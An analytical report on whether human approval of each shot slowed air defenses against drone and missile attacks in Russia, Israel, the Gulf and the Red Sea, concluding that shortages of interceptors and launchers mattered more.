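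This is still per-target approval, because a person chooses each target and fires. According to another www1.ru article (2026), the Yolka has no radio control channel after launch, so nobody can jam its controls or call it back.

The Yolka has a range of 1.6 kilometers, a ceiling of 800 meters and a top speed of 200 kilometers per hour, according to a manual that a Ukrainian analyst published (Volynskyi, 2026, *OSINT analysts reveal details of Russian interceptor drone that reaches 200 km/h*). At top speed, it gains only 400 meters on a drone flying at 150 kilometers per hour before reaching the end of its range. A soldier therefore has to launch it while the target is approaching or almost immediately after the target passes.

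Serhii Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian defense adviser, says the Yolka interceptor drone has a range of about 3 kilometers, works only in daylight and can't fly in rain, according to Defence Blog's *New specs emerge on mysterious Russian interceptor drone*. If he is right about daylight, the Yolka can contribute little to the ministry's overnight totals in November, when western Russia is dark for almost all of the counting period.

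TASS says soldiers in the Bryansk region used Yolka interceptor drones to shoot down 50 Lyuty drones, a Ukrainian long-range model. Unmanned Airspace's *Russian Yolka intercept drones take down 50 Ukrainian UAVs* marks the claim as unconfirmed. One soldier reported a hit at 3 to 4 kilometers, about twice the range in the manual. The soldiers may have had a later version of the Yolka, or the account may be exaggerated.

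### Plans for automatic fire

Russia was interested in removing the crew from air-defense systems long before Ukraine could send a thousand drones in a night. Studies for a robotic Pantsir followed attacks on Russia's Khmeimim air base in Syria, according to Meta-Defense (2019). In their first two years there, Pantsirs reportedly shot down just 16 drones, along with 54 rockets.

The clearest recent proposal is a Rostec subsidiary's software for factories and transport sites, which connects drone detectors with countermeasures and can activate them without waiting for a person. Rostec says this "eliminates the human factor", according to www1.ru's *Rostec has created a system that independently repels drone attacks* (2026). People still mark where drones may and may not fly, so they approve a rule for an area in advance. The consequences of a mistaken activation depend on the countermeasure,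 because an operator can switch off a jammer but can't undo gunfire.

Other Russian companies automate the guns:

- One system joins four trailers, each with four machine guns and an optical sight, to a radar and a command post, according to Lrytas' *Rusija skelbiasi turinti atsaką į dronų atakas* (2026).
- Another uses AI with a heavy machine gun on a remote-controlled naval mount, according to Russian state media in Sputnik's *Russia Rolls Out New AI-Powered Anti-Drone Weapon* (2026).

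As with Ukraine's turrets, a person may still fire the weapon. Claims like these also warrant caution because they help sell weapons. Bode and Watts cite an observation that defense companies often emphasize their products' autonomy in marketing and downplay it before the United Nations.

### Why drones still get through

Footage of the June 2026 attack on the Moscow refinery reportedly shows a Russian missile passing beneath a drone and hitting a storage tank (Orlova, 2026, *Russian Air Defense Missile Reportedly Hits Moscow Refinery in Failed Drone Intercept*). If so, the defenders had found a target, decided to fire and had a missile ready, but the shot missed. Faster approval could have helped only by leaving time for a second shot.

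Missiles may also have been scarce. Russia afterward placed another Pantsir, probably from the front line, near the refinery, according to Dubovyk's *Frontline Pantsir System Installed Near Moscow Oil Refinery* (2026). BlackSeaNews reports that it was visibly short of missiles, but the crew could have just fired or been waiting to reload. Ukrainian intelligence believes Russia may be using up interceptors faster than it can build them, according to CBS News' *Ukraine's deep strikes leaving Russia short on air defense missiles* (2026), but Ukraine has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Moving a Pantsir from the front would be better evidence of a shortage of launchers than of missiles.

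At the Yandex data centers, the gunfire shows that the defense had detected at least some of the drones and that nobody was withholding permission to shoot. The guns might have missed, run out of ammunition or had too many targets, and video from the ground can't show which.

Deep strikes make a general lack of time an unlikely explanation. In November 2026, Ukraine hit a refinery in Tatarstan about 1,130 kilometers from the front (Katola, 2026, *Ukraine is hitting Russian oil, petrochemicals, and strike bases*). A drone flying at 150 kilometers per hour needs about seven and a half hours to cover that distance. If commanders had tracked it continuously, they would have had hours to decide, although the last battery on the route might still have had only minutes.

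Withington points to sensors and planning. Most Russian air defenses were built for aircraft and missiles, and Ukraine has learned enough about them to find the gaps. The Institute for the Study of War says Russia's size and number of sites force "difficult decisions" about air defense, according to Радіо Свобода's *ISW* (2026). Those decisions concern where to put batteries, and commanders make them long before a drone is detected.

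Defense failures at air bases are harder to explain. Ukraine also struck a base for glide-bomb aircraft in November, but the part of the defense that failed can't be identified from the damage alone. In June 2025, Ukraine bypassed the outer defenses of Russian bases by launching quadcopters from trucks parked beside them. The guards had very little warning, so slow decisions could have contributed to the failure.

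There seems to be no public account of a Russian crew that had a clear track and a loaded launcher but lost the target while waiting for permission. Outside observers would find such a delay hard to spot, because a battery waiting for approval looks the same on video as one that has not detected the drone.

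## What ran short when Iran fired its large barrages?

In most of Iran's large barrages, the defenders seem to have run short of interceptors before they ran out of time to decide whether to fire. In April 2024, most of the American fighters in one formation fired all their missiles within about 20 minutes. In October 2024, Israeli batteries had no chance to reload. The wars of June 2025 and 2026 depleted the reserves of interceptors, and in 2026 Iran also damaged radars that the defense relied on. Crews and analysts don't describe any target that got through because a person approved fire too late, although one officer recalled that command and control couldn't keep up.

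Most of the figures in this table come from JINSA, a Washington institute that promotes American military cooperation with Israel.

| Attack | Drones | Cruise missiles | Ballistic missiles | Got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | about 170 | about 30 | 110 to 130 | 4 to 9 missiles |
| October 2024 | none | none | about 200 | 35 to 100 missiles |
| June 2025, 12 days | about 1,084 | not reported | 574 | 49 missiles, 2 drones |
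| February 28 to late March 2026 | about 3,770 | 28 | about 1,560 | over 90 missiles, over 180 drones |

### April 2024: hours of warning

Iran attacked Israel with drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles on the night of April 13, 2024, in retaliation for an Israeli strike on an Iranian compound in Damascus. According to *Forged Under Fire* (Hannah and Cicurel, 2025), the flight time was five to eight hours for the drones, one to two and a half hours for the cruise missiles and 12 minutes for the ballistic missiles. Iran launched the slowest weapons first so that all three would arrive together.

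This would have made it much harder to tell the weapons apart and divide the work. But the drones' long flight gave the defenders time to attack them far to the east. Hannah and Cicurel believe that if Israel had waited for the drones and cruise missiles to cross its border, it could not have engaged about 200 of them in time as well as the ballistic missiles.

The coalition divided the targets by what each member could hit. Only Israel and the United States had weapons that could stop the ballistic missiles. At least half of the missiles failed on their own, leaving 55 to 65 that threatened Israel. Israel's long-range Arrow interceptors destroyed most of them, and American forces destroyed six.

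Fighter jets defended against the drones and cruise missiles. Israeli pilots shot down roughly half, and American pilots shot down 70 to 80 of them. British, French, Jordanian and Saudi pilots shot down smaller numbers. Saudi Arabia and Jordan opened their airspace to coalition jets, Qatar shared raw radar data, and Germany refueled aircraft. An American operations center in Qatar coordinated the air forces.

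The U.S. Air Force also divided the airspace along the drones' expected routes into northern, middle and southern corridors and assigned four fighters to each, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Drones and Mass Salvo Attacks* (2025), which draws on interviews with Americans who took part. Coordination with Israel was basic, and Israeli pilots did not share a radio frequency with the coalition. Separate patrol areas helped make up for this by reducing the chance that two crews who couldn't talk to each other would chase the same drone.

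### How a fighter crew hunts a drone

A drone flying low over the desert moves at about the speed of a fast car, so the crew of an F-15E has to make sure a radar contact isn't a vehicle before firing at it. The pilot works the radar and flies the jet, while the weapons officer points an infrared camera at the contact. They check a moving map for roads and look for headlights. If the contact meets the rules of engagement, they fire, usually with a heat-seeking missile.

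Sometimes one check was enough for many drones. Major Benjamin Coffey and Captain Lacie Hester picked up 20 to 30 contacts in their first sweep, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Silver Star Airpower*. Hester saw that the area had no roads, so none of the contacts could be cars. That completed the slowest part of identification, though the crews still had to aim and fire at each drone separately.

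British jets had older radars that normally filter out slow objects. With the filter off, the radar showed everything that moved against the desert, so American crews pointed out the drones to the British crews over a data link.

Most of the fighters in Coffey's formation fired all eight of their missiles in about 20 minutes, or one every two and a half minutes. A 15-second approval for each shot would have taken only a tenth of that time. The twelve jets in the three corridors carried 88 missiles, so even if every shot had hit, they could have destroyed fewer than half of the roughly 200 drones and cruise missiles.

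Crews with no missiles left looked for other ways to help. Some tried to hit drones with laser-guided bombs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How F-15s Tried to Take Down Iranian Drones with Laser-Guided Bombs* (2025). Coffey and Hester slowed and descended to fire their cannon at a drone they could barely see, as they recounted in The War Zone's *F-15E Pilot Recounts Having To Switch To Guns After Missiles Ran Dry*. Another crew had nothing left to fire but could still find targets and decide which to attack, and it stayed for 10 to 15 minutes to direct newly arrived fighters with its radar.

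Darkness made all this more dangerous. The flash of each launch blinded pilots wearing night-vision goggles, and they had to fly on instruments at low altitude until they could see again. Debris from intercepted ballistic missiles fell through the corridors the jets used to return to base. Ground crews refueled and rearmed the jets while more debris fell.

Because the drones were slow, aircrews could let some pass, deal with those in front and then turn around to catch the rest, which they could not do with ballistic missiles. A jet flying at 420 miles per hour can catch a drone flying at 120 from 20 miles behind in four minutes, during which the drone covers 8 miles.

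In April, therefore, the rounds ready to fire ran out, which counts as a limit on launchers and crews. The base had more missiles, and Fifteenth Air Force describes jets landing, rearming and returning to the fight. Ground launchers can run out even sooner. At Al Tanf, an American outpost in Syria, a launcher for the Coyote interceptor held two missiles. The operator had to fire both at one drone, and reloading took about 45 minutes.

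### October 2024: no time to reload

On October 1, 2024, Iran fired about 200 ballistic missiles and none of its slower weapons. This cut the response time from hours to minutes, and most of the coalition could not help. The United States intercepted six missiles, as it had in April, and Israel had to deal with the rest.

Estimates of how many got through vary widely. Hannah and Cicurel give about 35. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) counts 44 or 45, including 32 at the Nevatim air base. *Shielded by Fire* (Cicurel, 2025) cites officials who said about 100 struck Israeli bases. Even the lowest estimate is about four times the highest for April.

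*Shallow Ramparts* attributes the difference partly to timing. Iran coordinated launches from several bases so that Israel could not reload its launchers between waves, and it aimed most of the missiles at Nevatim. A similar limit applies to THAAD, an American missile-defense system that reached Israel only after this attack. A THAAD battery holds 48 interceptors, so if the crew fires two at each target, it can engage 24 missiles before reloading. Approving shots faster would not let it engage a twenty-fifth.

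Approving each shot separately might still have been possible. About 180 missiles reached Israeli airspace, so at 15 seconds each, approval would have taken 45 minutes of operator time. Approving them all within the same five minutes would have required nine operators, who could have been spread over several batteries. A ballistic missile is also easier to identify than a drone, because few other objects follow such a path and radar can predict where it will land. There seems to be no public account of how Israeli crews divided these decisions.

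Israel also chose to let some missiles land. Its Arrow interceptors were few and expensive, so it saved them for populated areas and critical sites, especially radars. It had moved aircraft to safety and expected repairs at remote bases to cost less than the interceptors. Because people decided not to fire at these missiles, the hits aren't evidence that humans were too slow. Loaded launchers and Arrow interceptors were the first things to run short, but the public record doesn't show which of the two did so earlier.

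### June 2025: twelve days of smaller waves

Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025. Iran had planned to respond with 500 to 1,000 ballistic missiles, according to Cicurel, but Israeli strikes on its missile bases limited the immediate response to about 100 drones. The first significant wave of missiles came 18 hours after the war began. Iran then fired an average of 48 missiles a day, about a quarter of the number it had fired on October 1, 2024.

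The drones did very little damage. Israel stopped 473, its partners stopped 160, and only two entered Israeli territory. The rest, more than 40 percent of those launched, failed on the way. Helicopters and electronic warfare were especially effective against the drones.

Israel and the United States tried to intercept 322 ballistic missiles and destroyed 273, a success rate of 85 percent. Israel's defense ministry put the rate at 86 percent, according to Binnie's *Israeli MoD says 86% of Iranian ballistic missiles were intercepted*. Most of the other missiles probably failed in flight or fell on open ground.

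The Arrow system's software combined data from all the Israeli and American units and recommended which of them should fire, at which missile and in what order. A person can still approve each recommendation, although it isn't publicly known how often operators changed one.

Iran's smaller and more frequent waves, which began on June 18, had higher hit rates than its earlier barrages. If the defenders had mainly lacked time to decide, the larger barrages should have had the higher hit rates. Hit rates rose partly because Iran had switched to heavier and more accurate missiles. Israel may also have been saving ammunition, since Israeli media hinted at a growing shortage of Arrow interceptors, according to the BESA Center's *The Israel–Iran War*.

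American interceptor use is better documented. U.S. forces fired more than 150 THAAD interceptors, enough to fill three batteries, and about 80 SM-3s, which warships launch at ballistic missiles. That was roughly a quarter of the U.S. stock of each. Replacing the THAAD interceptors would take about a year and a half even if the manufacturer sold none to other countries. Ships also had to return to port to reload.

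Israel has not published how many interceptors it fired. Analysts who counted launches in videos found at least 34 Arrow-3 and about 9 Arrow-2 interceptors, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Exhaustion and Inflection*, but the videos cover only parts of the war. Cicurel estimates that the United States fired almost 70 percent of all interceptors. That would put the total near 330, barely one for each missile engaged. Defenders often fire two or more at a target, so Israel probably fired a larger share than this estimate implies.

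### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Iran fired more than 430 ballistic missiles on the first day, more than twice as many as in October 2024. But it spread its fire across more than a dozen countries. By the second week it was launching fewer than 30 a day because American and Israeli strikes had destroyed many of its launchers.

*The Eroding Shield* (Cicurel, 2026) reports that the defenders stopped over 90 percent of Iran's missiles and drones in the first weeks. It attributes this partly to Iran spreading its fire across several countries, which kept it from overwhelming any one of them for long. Iran may have authorized regional commanders to fire at preset targets in case Israel killed its leaders. That would have helped Iran keep firing but made it harder to concentrate its missiles.

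About half of the strikes on Gulf states targeted the United Arab Emirates. By the ceasefire of April 8, the country had intercepted 2,256 drones and 537 ballistic missiles, according to official figures cited by Tel Aviv University's Elrom Center. That averages about 70 interceptions a day, which one operator could approve in less than 20 minutes at 15 seconds each, but the daily number was higher in the first days.

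Time pressure was greatest in the Gulf. A ballistic missile from Iran can reach Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar or the Emirates in three to ten minutes, but takes 12 to 15 minutes to reach Israel. If detection takes 30 seconds and the interceptor needs a minute to reach the missile, a three-minute flight leaves 90 seconds for decisions, enough for one operator to approve six shots. A 12-minute flight leaves ten and a half minutes. The Gulf airspace was also crowded, and on March 1 Kuwaiti air defenses shot down three American F-15Es.

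Iran also targeted sensors early, damaging radars and communications equipment at seven American military sites, including an early-warning radar in Qatar worth about $1.1 billion. Cicurel thinks drones could reach several of these sites because radars built to watch high altitudes can't reliably detect a low-flying Shahed. Losing a radar makes other shortages worse. Defenders detect missiles later, which leaves less time to decide, and poorer tracking can force them to fire more interceptors at each target. Iran was still targeting radars in November, when it said it had sent six drones against an American air-defense radar, according to The Irish Times' *Bahrain intercepts Iranian aerial attacks as Tehran says it attacked US base* (2026).

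Drones scored about twice as many hits as ballistic missiles, perhaps mainly because Iran launched more of them. Cicurel counts just over 180 hits from 3,770 drones, about 5 percent, and just over 90 from 1,560 missiles, about 6 percent. These totals don't clearly support his conclusion that drones evaded interception more often, although they also include weapons that failed on their own.

In the first two weeks, 3 percent of the missiles fired at Israel hit populated areas. From March 13 to 22, the average hit rate rose to roughly 27 percent, even though Iran was firing far fewer missiles by then. Cluster warheads, which scatter dozens of small bombs over several miles, caused most of the increase. Israeli officials reportedly acknowledged that they were not trying to intercept some of these bombs, in order to save interceptors for larger warheads.

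### How far the stocks fell

The next table estimates how much of each stock the defenders used in 2026. The Gulf figures come from Cicurel and the American ones from CSIS. Stars and Stripes (2026) and Army Times' *Iran war depleted US Patriot missile stockpiles, creating readiness challenges* (2026) covered CSIS's July analysis. The Libertarian Institute's *US Used Over Half of Its Advanced Missile Interceptors During Iran War* (2026) reported CSIS's April estimates, which include the two missiles that warships fire.

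| Stock | Share used | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Bahrain, Patriot | 87% | March |
| Emirates and Kuwait, Patriot | about 75% each | March |
| Qatar, Patriot | about 40% | March |
| Saudi Arabia, all interceptors | about 10% | March |
| United States, Patriot | about 65% | July |
| United States, THAAD | 38% to 48% | July |
| United States, SM-3 | up to 61% | April |
| United States, SM-6 | up to 32% | April |

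These estimates are rough. In April, CSIS thought the United States had started the war with 360 THAAD interceptors and had used as many as 290. By July it had raised the starting figure to 452 and estimated that 234 to 278 were left, so at most 218 had been used. Patriot stocks had fallen to between 759 and 827.

The shortage arose partly because interceptors were unevenly distributed among countries. Bahrain had nearly run out while Saudi Arabia still had most of its interceptors, and Cicurel recommends letting whichever country has the best shot take it. Israel and the United States had agreed in advance on who would fire at what, which helped determine whose stock shrank. Under that agreement, American forces fired more than 200 THAAD interceptors and more than 100 ship-launched missiles to defend Israel, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. bears brunt of Israel’s missile defense,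 Pentagon assessments show* (2026). Israel fired fewer than 100 Arrows and about 90 of its medium-range David's Sling interceptors.

The United States received 172 Patriot interceptors in fiscal year 2026 and had used more than 1,000 by May, according to Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026). At that delivery rate, replacing them would take about six years, though CSIS expected higher production to restore stocks by 2029 if the fighting did not resume.

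It did resume, at a lower rate. Park warns in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that low stocks may force the defenders to take more risks with interceptions. Firing one interceptor at a time saves ammunition but takes longer, so a shortage can also leave less time for human decisions.

### The turn to Ukrainian methods

Early in the war, a Shahed hit the U.S. Navy's headquarters in Bahrain in daylight. The United States and its Gulf partners then hurried to adopt the cheap defenses Ukraine had developed, according to FPRI. By late March, Ukraine had sent 228 drone-defense specialists to five countries in the region. The United States had sent 10,000 Merops interceptor drones, and Gulf states were trying to buy Ukrainian Stings.

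These interceptors cannot stop ballistic missiles, but they save Patriots for that job. Their users face the same shortages of pilots and good radar tracks as Ukraine. Crews in the Gulf also have less time to get an interceptor into position because the distances are short.

On November 18, Kuwait reported its first Iranian attack since September, and Bahrain said it had intercepted Iranian weapons for the third time that week (Alashray, 2026, *Iran attacks US bases in Gulf countries despite diplomatic efforts*). There seem to be no public figures for how many Iranian drones the new interceptors have destroyed.

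### Did late approval let anything through?

Major Clayton Wicks, who was monitoring the April 2024 battle from the ground, provides the closest thing to such evidence. The first message he saw was that an F-16 had run out of missiles, and he remembered thinking, "Command and control can't keep up." He was describing headquarters falling behind on what its pilots were doing. The pilots kept firing, and Air & Space Forces Magazine doesn't report that any of them lost a target while waiting for permission.

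According to the June 2025 figures, defenders engaged 322 missiles and destroyed 273. The difference, 49, is exactly the number that hit populated areas, bases or infrastructure. If the 322 was counted independently, the defenders tried to stop every missile that did damage, which seems to rule out late approval almost completely. But someone may have calculated 322 by adding the hits to the interceptions, in which case the match is not evidence.

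Some of the worst hits of 2026 also followed failed interception attempts. On March 21, Israeli defenses tried several times to stop two missiles heading for the towns of Dimona and Arad. Both got through and injured nearly 200 people.

Late approval to fire is most plausible in the Gulf, where flight times were shortest and drones hit many sites. The public record rarely shows whether crews there had seen a particular drone, had a weapon in range or were waiting for an order.

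## How did warship crews decide to fire in the Red Sea?

Warship officers generally decided on each target separately. Against ballistic missiles they had seconds, enough to confirm that a missile was coming toward them but not to debate the response. Against drones they usually had minutes, which they needed because a drone can look like an airplane on radar. Officers who have spoken publicly don't seem to describe any target that got through because a crew was waiting for permission to fire. They worried more about confusing radar tracks, equipment breakdowns and the number of missiles on board.

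### What the Houthis fired

The Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls about a third of Yemen, began their campaign in October 2023. They used three kinds of weapon, often together. Their one-way attack drones are cheap and slow. Their cruise missiles are faster and can fly low over the sea, where a ship's radar may not detect them until late. Their anti-ship ballistic missiles were the first of their type used in combat. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, deputy commander of American forces in the Middle East, puts their speed at about 3,000 miles per hour in Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, a transcript of a *60 Minutes* broadcast.

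In the first 15 months, the Houthis attacked merchant ships 140 times and U.S. Navy warships 170 times, according to Defense One's *Shore-based analysts help US warships fine-tune for imminent Red Sea combat* (2025). American forces shot down 480 drones, or about one a day across the whole force. The attacks paused in January 2025 after a ceasefire between Israel and Hamas. By April, a French frigate was again firing its gun at a drone, according to The Aviationist's *French FREMM frigate shoots drone with gun* (2025).

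Navy ships fired 220 missiles and 160 shells during those 15 months. *Navy's Fight in Red Sea Used 220 Missiles* (2025) reports 380 engagements, but that is probably the number of shots fired, since 220 and 160 add up to 380.

Some attacks combined ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and drones. The destroyer USS Spruance shot down three ballistic missiles, three cruise missiles and seven drones in one fight, according to *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired* (Ziezulewicz, 2025). CENTCOM (2024), the American command for the region, reports that USS Stockdale and USS O'Kane together defeated three ballistic missiles, three drones and a cruise missile on a passage that ended on December 1, 2024.

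Early in 2024, interceptions in the Red Sea had mostly involved one or two targets at a time, according to Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). These fights therefore tested how fast a crew could decide whether to fire much more than how many targets it could handle at once.

### Who gives the order

On an American warship, the order to fire comes from the combat information center, a dim room full of screens where 10 to 20 sailors keep watch. The tactical action officer runs the center. Some sailors follow aircraft and missiles, while others watch for boats and submarines or match radio signals to radar tracks. Many listen to a different voice circuit in each ear, according to *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025).

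Rear Admiral Marc Miguez, who commanded a carrier strike group in the Red Sea, said his captains had "delegated authority to engage." When they face a threat, they "don't need to ask me or anyone else," he told Fabey (2024) in *US Navy Red Sea operations provide lessons for Western Pacific*.

The captain in turn delegates to the tactical action officer, because a captain has to sleep during months under threat and an officer with 20 seconds to respond has no time to send for him. When a ship must act immediately, the tactical action officer may make the final decision, according to the encyclopedia article *Tactical Action Officer*.

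To delegate safely, a captain has to decide in advance what the watch should do in the most likely situations. Commander Jeremy Robertson, captain of the destroyer USS Carney, said his crew carried out "pre-planned responses," according to Military Times. The wording of these plans doesn't seem to be public. The plans resemble group approval because someone chooses the response before the target appears. But an officer still has to judge whether a particular track fits the plan and then order the shot.

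The arrangement depends on every watch team being good enough, since an attack can come during any shift. Carney's leaders told the Naval War College they had made sure of this, according to The National Interest's *USS Carney's Epic Deployment*. This may be harder on other ships. A former destroyer captain told Ziezulewicz that some sailors train with a team for months and then move to another job before the ship deploys.

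### USS Carney's ten hours

The USS Carney received orders to go to the Middle East the day before its first fight. At about 4 p.m. on October 19, 2023, the crew heard an order over the loudspeaker to clear the weather decks, the parts of the ship open to the air. Justin Parker, a radar technician, had never heard that order before. He recalled then hearing missiles leave the ship and the 5-inch gun fire (Rooney, 2024, *USS Carney*).

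Over ten hours, Carney shot down 15 drones and four land-attack cruise missiles. The Pentagon later said the weapons were heading for Israel, according to Navy Times' *How one warship thwarting a Houthi attack* (2024). The Navy calls the engagement the most intense combat by one of its warships since World War II.

Even so, at 15 seconds each, nineteen approvals would have taken less than five minutes of those ten hours. If all nineteen targets had arrived within a single hour, approving fire would have occupied one officer for only 8 percent of it. The attack would have used a much larger share of the ship's missiles. A ship of Carney's class carries up to 90 anti-aircraft missiles, according to Task & Purpose's *Sailors on USS Carney recall tense night of combat*. Firing two at each target would have used 38 of them, though Carney saved some by using its gun.

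Carney shot down another 14 drones on December 16. By the time it went home in May 2024, it had fought 51 engagements in about six months, roughly two a week. It had also destroyed a medium-range ballistic missile that Iran launched.

### Nine to twenty seconds

When the Houthis launched an anti-ship ballistic missile, Carney's crew had to work out whether it was inbound and whether their weapons could reach it, and make sure nobody was on deck near the launchers. "From start to finish, it's anywhere from nine to 20 seconds," Robertson told reporters after the ship's return (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). He said this required complete confidence in his tactical action officers, the watch teams and the ship's systems.

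Other officers have given figures from 9 seconds to two minutes in the *60 Minutes* transcript, in BBC's *On board HMS Diamond as it faces Houthi attacks* and on Forces News, a British military broadcaster. Most of the differences arise because the officers were measuring different things.

| Who gave the figure | Time | What it seems to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Robertson, USS Carney | 9 to 20 seconds | The crew's response from start to finish |
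| Vice Admiral Cooper | 9 to 15 seconds | The captain's time to decide |
| Commander Justin Smith, USS Mason | 1 to 2 minutes | Warning before the missile arrives |
| Officers of HMS Diamond | 2 minutes | Time to react after a launch alert |
| Tom Sharpe, former Royal Navy commander | 30 seconds | His own estimate of the warning at 2,000 miles per hour |

A minute or two of warning can leave a crew only seconds to decide whether to fire. Suppose, using invented figures, that the crew must destroy the missile at least 10 miles away and the interceptor needs 20 seconds to get there. At 3,000 miles per hour, the missile covers its last 10 miles in 12 seconds, so the crew must fire at least 32 seconds before it would hit. One minute of warning then leaves 28 seconds before the crew must fire, and two minutes leave 88. The radar needs part of that time to establish where the missile is going.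 This rough result is consistent with the officers' figures.

An officer who needed 15 seconds for each approval could approve only one shot with 28 seconds of warning and five with 88. Six ballistic missiles arriving together would have been too many for one officer even with the longer warning. Public accounts of the fights don't give the spacing between missiles, so it isn't clear how close any crew came to this limit.

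Crews sometimes decided quickly not to fire. One night the Houthis launched four anti-ship ballistic missiles while a BBC team was in the operations room of HMS Diamond, a British destroyer. At 8:35 p.m. someone shouted "fireball" to announce the first launch, and the crew put on protective hoods and tracked the missile. None of the four threatened the ship, so the crew held fire. Firing at every launch would have wasted at least four of Diamond's missiles, which cost more than £1 million each.

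### Minutes for a drone

The crew of the Italian destroyer Caio Duilio had time to check before firing on a drone in March 2024. They detected an unknown object 8 miles away after sunset, confirmed at 6 miles that it was not an allied aircraft and opened fire at 4 miles, according to ItaMilRadar's *New details on the action of the ITS Caio Duilio* (2024). The drone's speed isn't public. If it was flying at 100 knots and the distances are in nautical miles, the crew had 2 minutes and 24 seconds between detecting it and firing, and the drone would have needed the same time again to reach the ship.

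Captain Andrea Quondamatteo used some of this time to radio the aircraft and tell it to change course, according to L'Unione Sarda's *The Commander of the Duilio*. He made the firing decision himself. The ship's gun fired two bursts of three shells, the second before the first had reached the target.

Crews needed the extra time because drones are harder to identify than ballistic missiles. One serving officer told Ziezulewicz that he would know at once what a missile from Yemen was, but that drones "just act like airplanes." The former destroyer captain said an officer usually checks an unknown track by selecting it and examining its speed, height, direction and other signals, which sailors call "hook and look." An object flying toward an aircraft carrier at 10,000 feet and 340 knots is probably a returning American jet. But if a drone crosses near it on the same bearing, the radar or a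 sailor can swap the two tracks, and someone has to check both again. The former captain called this hard with a couple of aircraft and "really hard" with 15.

Crews had the least time to decide when facing ballistic missiles, which were also the easiest threats to identify. A few seconds are enough to recognize a ballistic missile, but approving fire at an unknown drone that quickly would be risky with many friendly jets in the air.

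### British and French practice

The Royal Navy's *Diamond downs drone number nine in her third action* (2024) gives an unusually detailed account of one decision to fire. On January 27, 2024, HMS Diamond's sensors picked up a drone moving from land toward the Gulf of Aden. Able Seaman Shearer Rickerby tracked it, and the team determined that it was a threat. The Air Warfare Officer, Lieutenant Commander Lee Funnell, was then responsible for deciding whether to fire, rather than the captain. The order named a single track, GY405. Diamond fired one missile, and Funnell and Rickerby watched on their screens as it hit.

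Diamond's hardest night was January 9, when the Houthis sent 18 drones. The ship destroyed six with missiles and one with a 30-millimeter cannon, which a sailor aimed in the dark while the ship was moving. The BBC says he operated the cannon remotely from the operations room, while Forces News' *Sailor who saved lives after shooting down Houthi drone with 30mm cannon* says he aimed it manually, without targeting technology. Both could be true if he steered it by remote control.

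French crews also used helicopters. On March 20, 2024, a French warship detected a drone threatening merchant ships and guided its helicopter toward it. The helicopter crew shot the drone down with a machine gun after radio warnings to nearby ships to keep clear, according to *French helicopter destroys Houthi attack UAV* (2024), a statement from the European Union's naval mission, EUNAVFOR Aspides. Like the pilot of an interceptor drone, a helicopter crew can look at the target from close range before firing. The method also saves the ship's missiles, but it ties up a helicopter for each drone and doesn't work against ballistic missiles.

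*French Frigate Captain Describes Frenetic Red Sea Combat* (Newdick, 2024) reports that the French frigate Alsace fought off at least six drone attacks and three ballistic missile attacks in 71 days, using missiles, its 76-millimeter gun, machine guns and its helicopter. The Danish frigate Iver Huitfeldt had less success with similar weapons. During one drone attack, it could not launch its missiles for half an hour and up to half of its shells exploded too early, faults that faster approval to fire would not have fixed.

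### USS Gravely's last line of defense

On January 30, 2024, a Houthi cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun destroyed it. American destroyers had previously stopped such missiles at 8 miles or more, according to CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*. A cruise missile flying at a typical speed of 600 miles per hour covers a mile in six seconds.

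Phalanx is a computer-controlled gun that can fire up to 4,500 rounds a minute and can find and engage targets automatically. The Navy has not disclosed which mode Gravely's crew used, so the incident is weak evidence that a machine had to take over from a person, although that is more plausible here than in any other case in this campaign.

It is also unclear why the missile got so close, and a defense official declined to explain. Jan van Tol, a retired warship captain, told Navy Times that it may have flown too low for the radar to see it early, or that the ship may have fired other weapons and missed. Low flight alone would probably have left the crew more time. By the radar horizon formula, a radar 15 meters above the water can detect a missile flying at 5 meters from about 25 kilometers away. A missile traveling at 600 miles per hour would cover that distance in about a minute and a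 half. Gravely's crew may have detected the missile when it was closer than that, hesitated over what it was, or missed with an earlier shot.

### How much approval was left

Warship crews in the Red Sea seem to have kept approving fire on each target separately, with the possible exception of the crew of USS Gravely. American officers have not said whether Aegis, the combat system that links a destroyer's radar to its weapons, ever launched a missile without an officer's order.

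A commander can still approve fire when a weapon system is fully automated. Before the campaign, the crew of the French destroyer Forbin set its weapon system to full automation for a test firing against a supersonic target, and the commander approved the shot, according to an account on the U.S. Navy website.

The quality of the officers' decisions varied with the target. Against a ballistic missile, they had 9 to 20 seconds, which is between the times for a bare click and a careful check in the earlier staffing table. They relied on the radar's estimate of the missile's path and could not verify it independently. Against drones, they had time to make radio calls, check the track again and sometimes use a camera or a helicopter. More time did not guarantee a correct decision, since the American cruiser Gettysburg and the German frigate Hessen both fired on friendly aircraft.

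Fatigue also affected the people giving approval. The Royal Navy's *HMS Diamond recognised by US Navy* (2025) describes engagements that lasted seconds and came after many hours of watching the sky. Diamond's crew mostly worked shifts of 8 to 12 hours, and their captain told the BBC that the concentration was exhausting.

### New tactics, software and training

The most visible change was the use of cheaper weapons against drones. American ships' standard missiles cost about $2 million to $4 million each. *Fleet at Risk as Navy Struggles to Refill Missile Stores* (2025) reports that by mid-2024 the Navy was turning to smaller Sidewinder and Hellfire missiles, and that crews also used their 5-inch guns. Robertson said the drones were predictable enough for Carney to get into a good position to use its gun.

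Switching from large missiles to guns affected the decision to fire as well as the cost. A gun has a shorter range, so the crew has longer to identify the drone before firing but less time to try again if the gun misses. Guns make most sense against a few slow drones.

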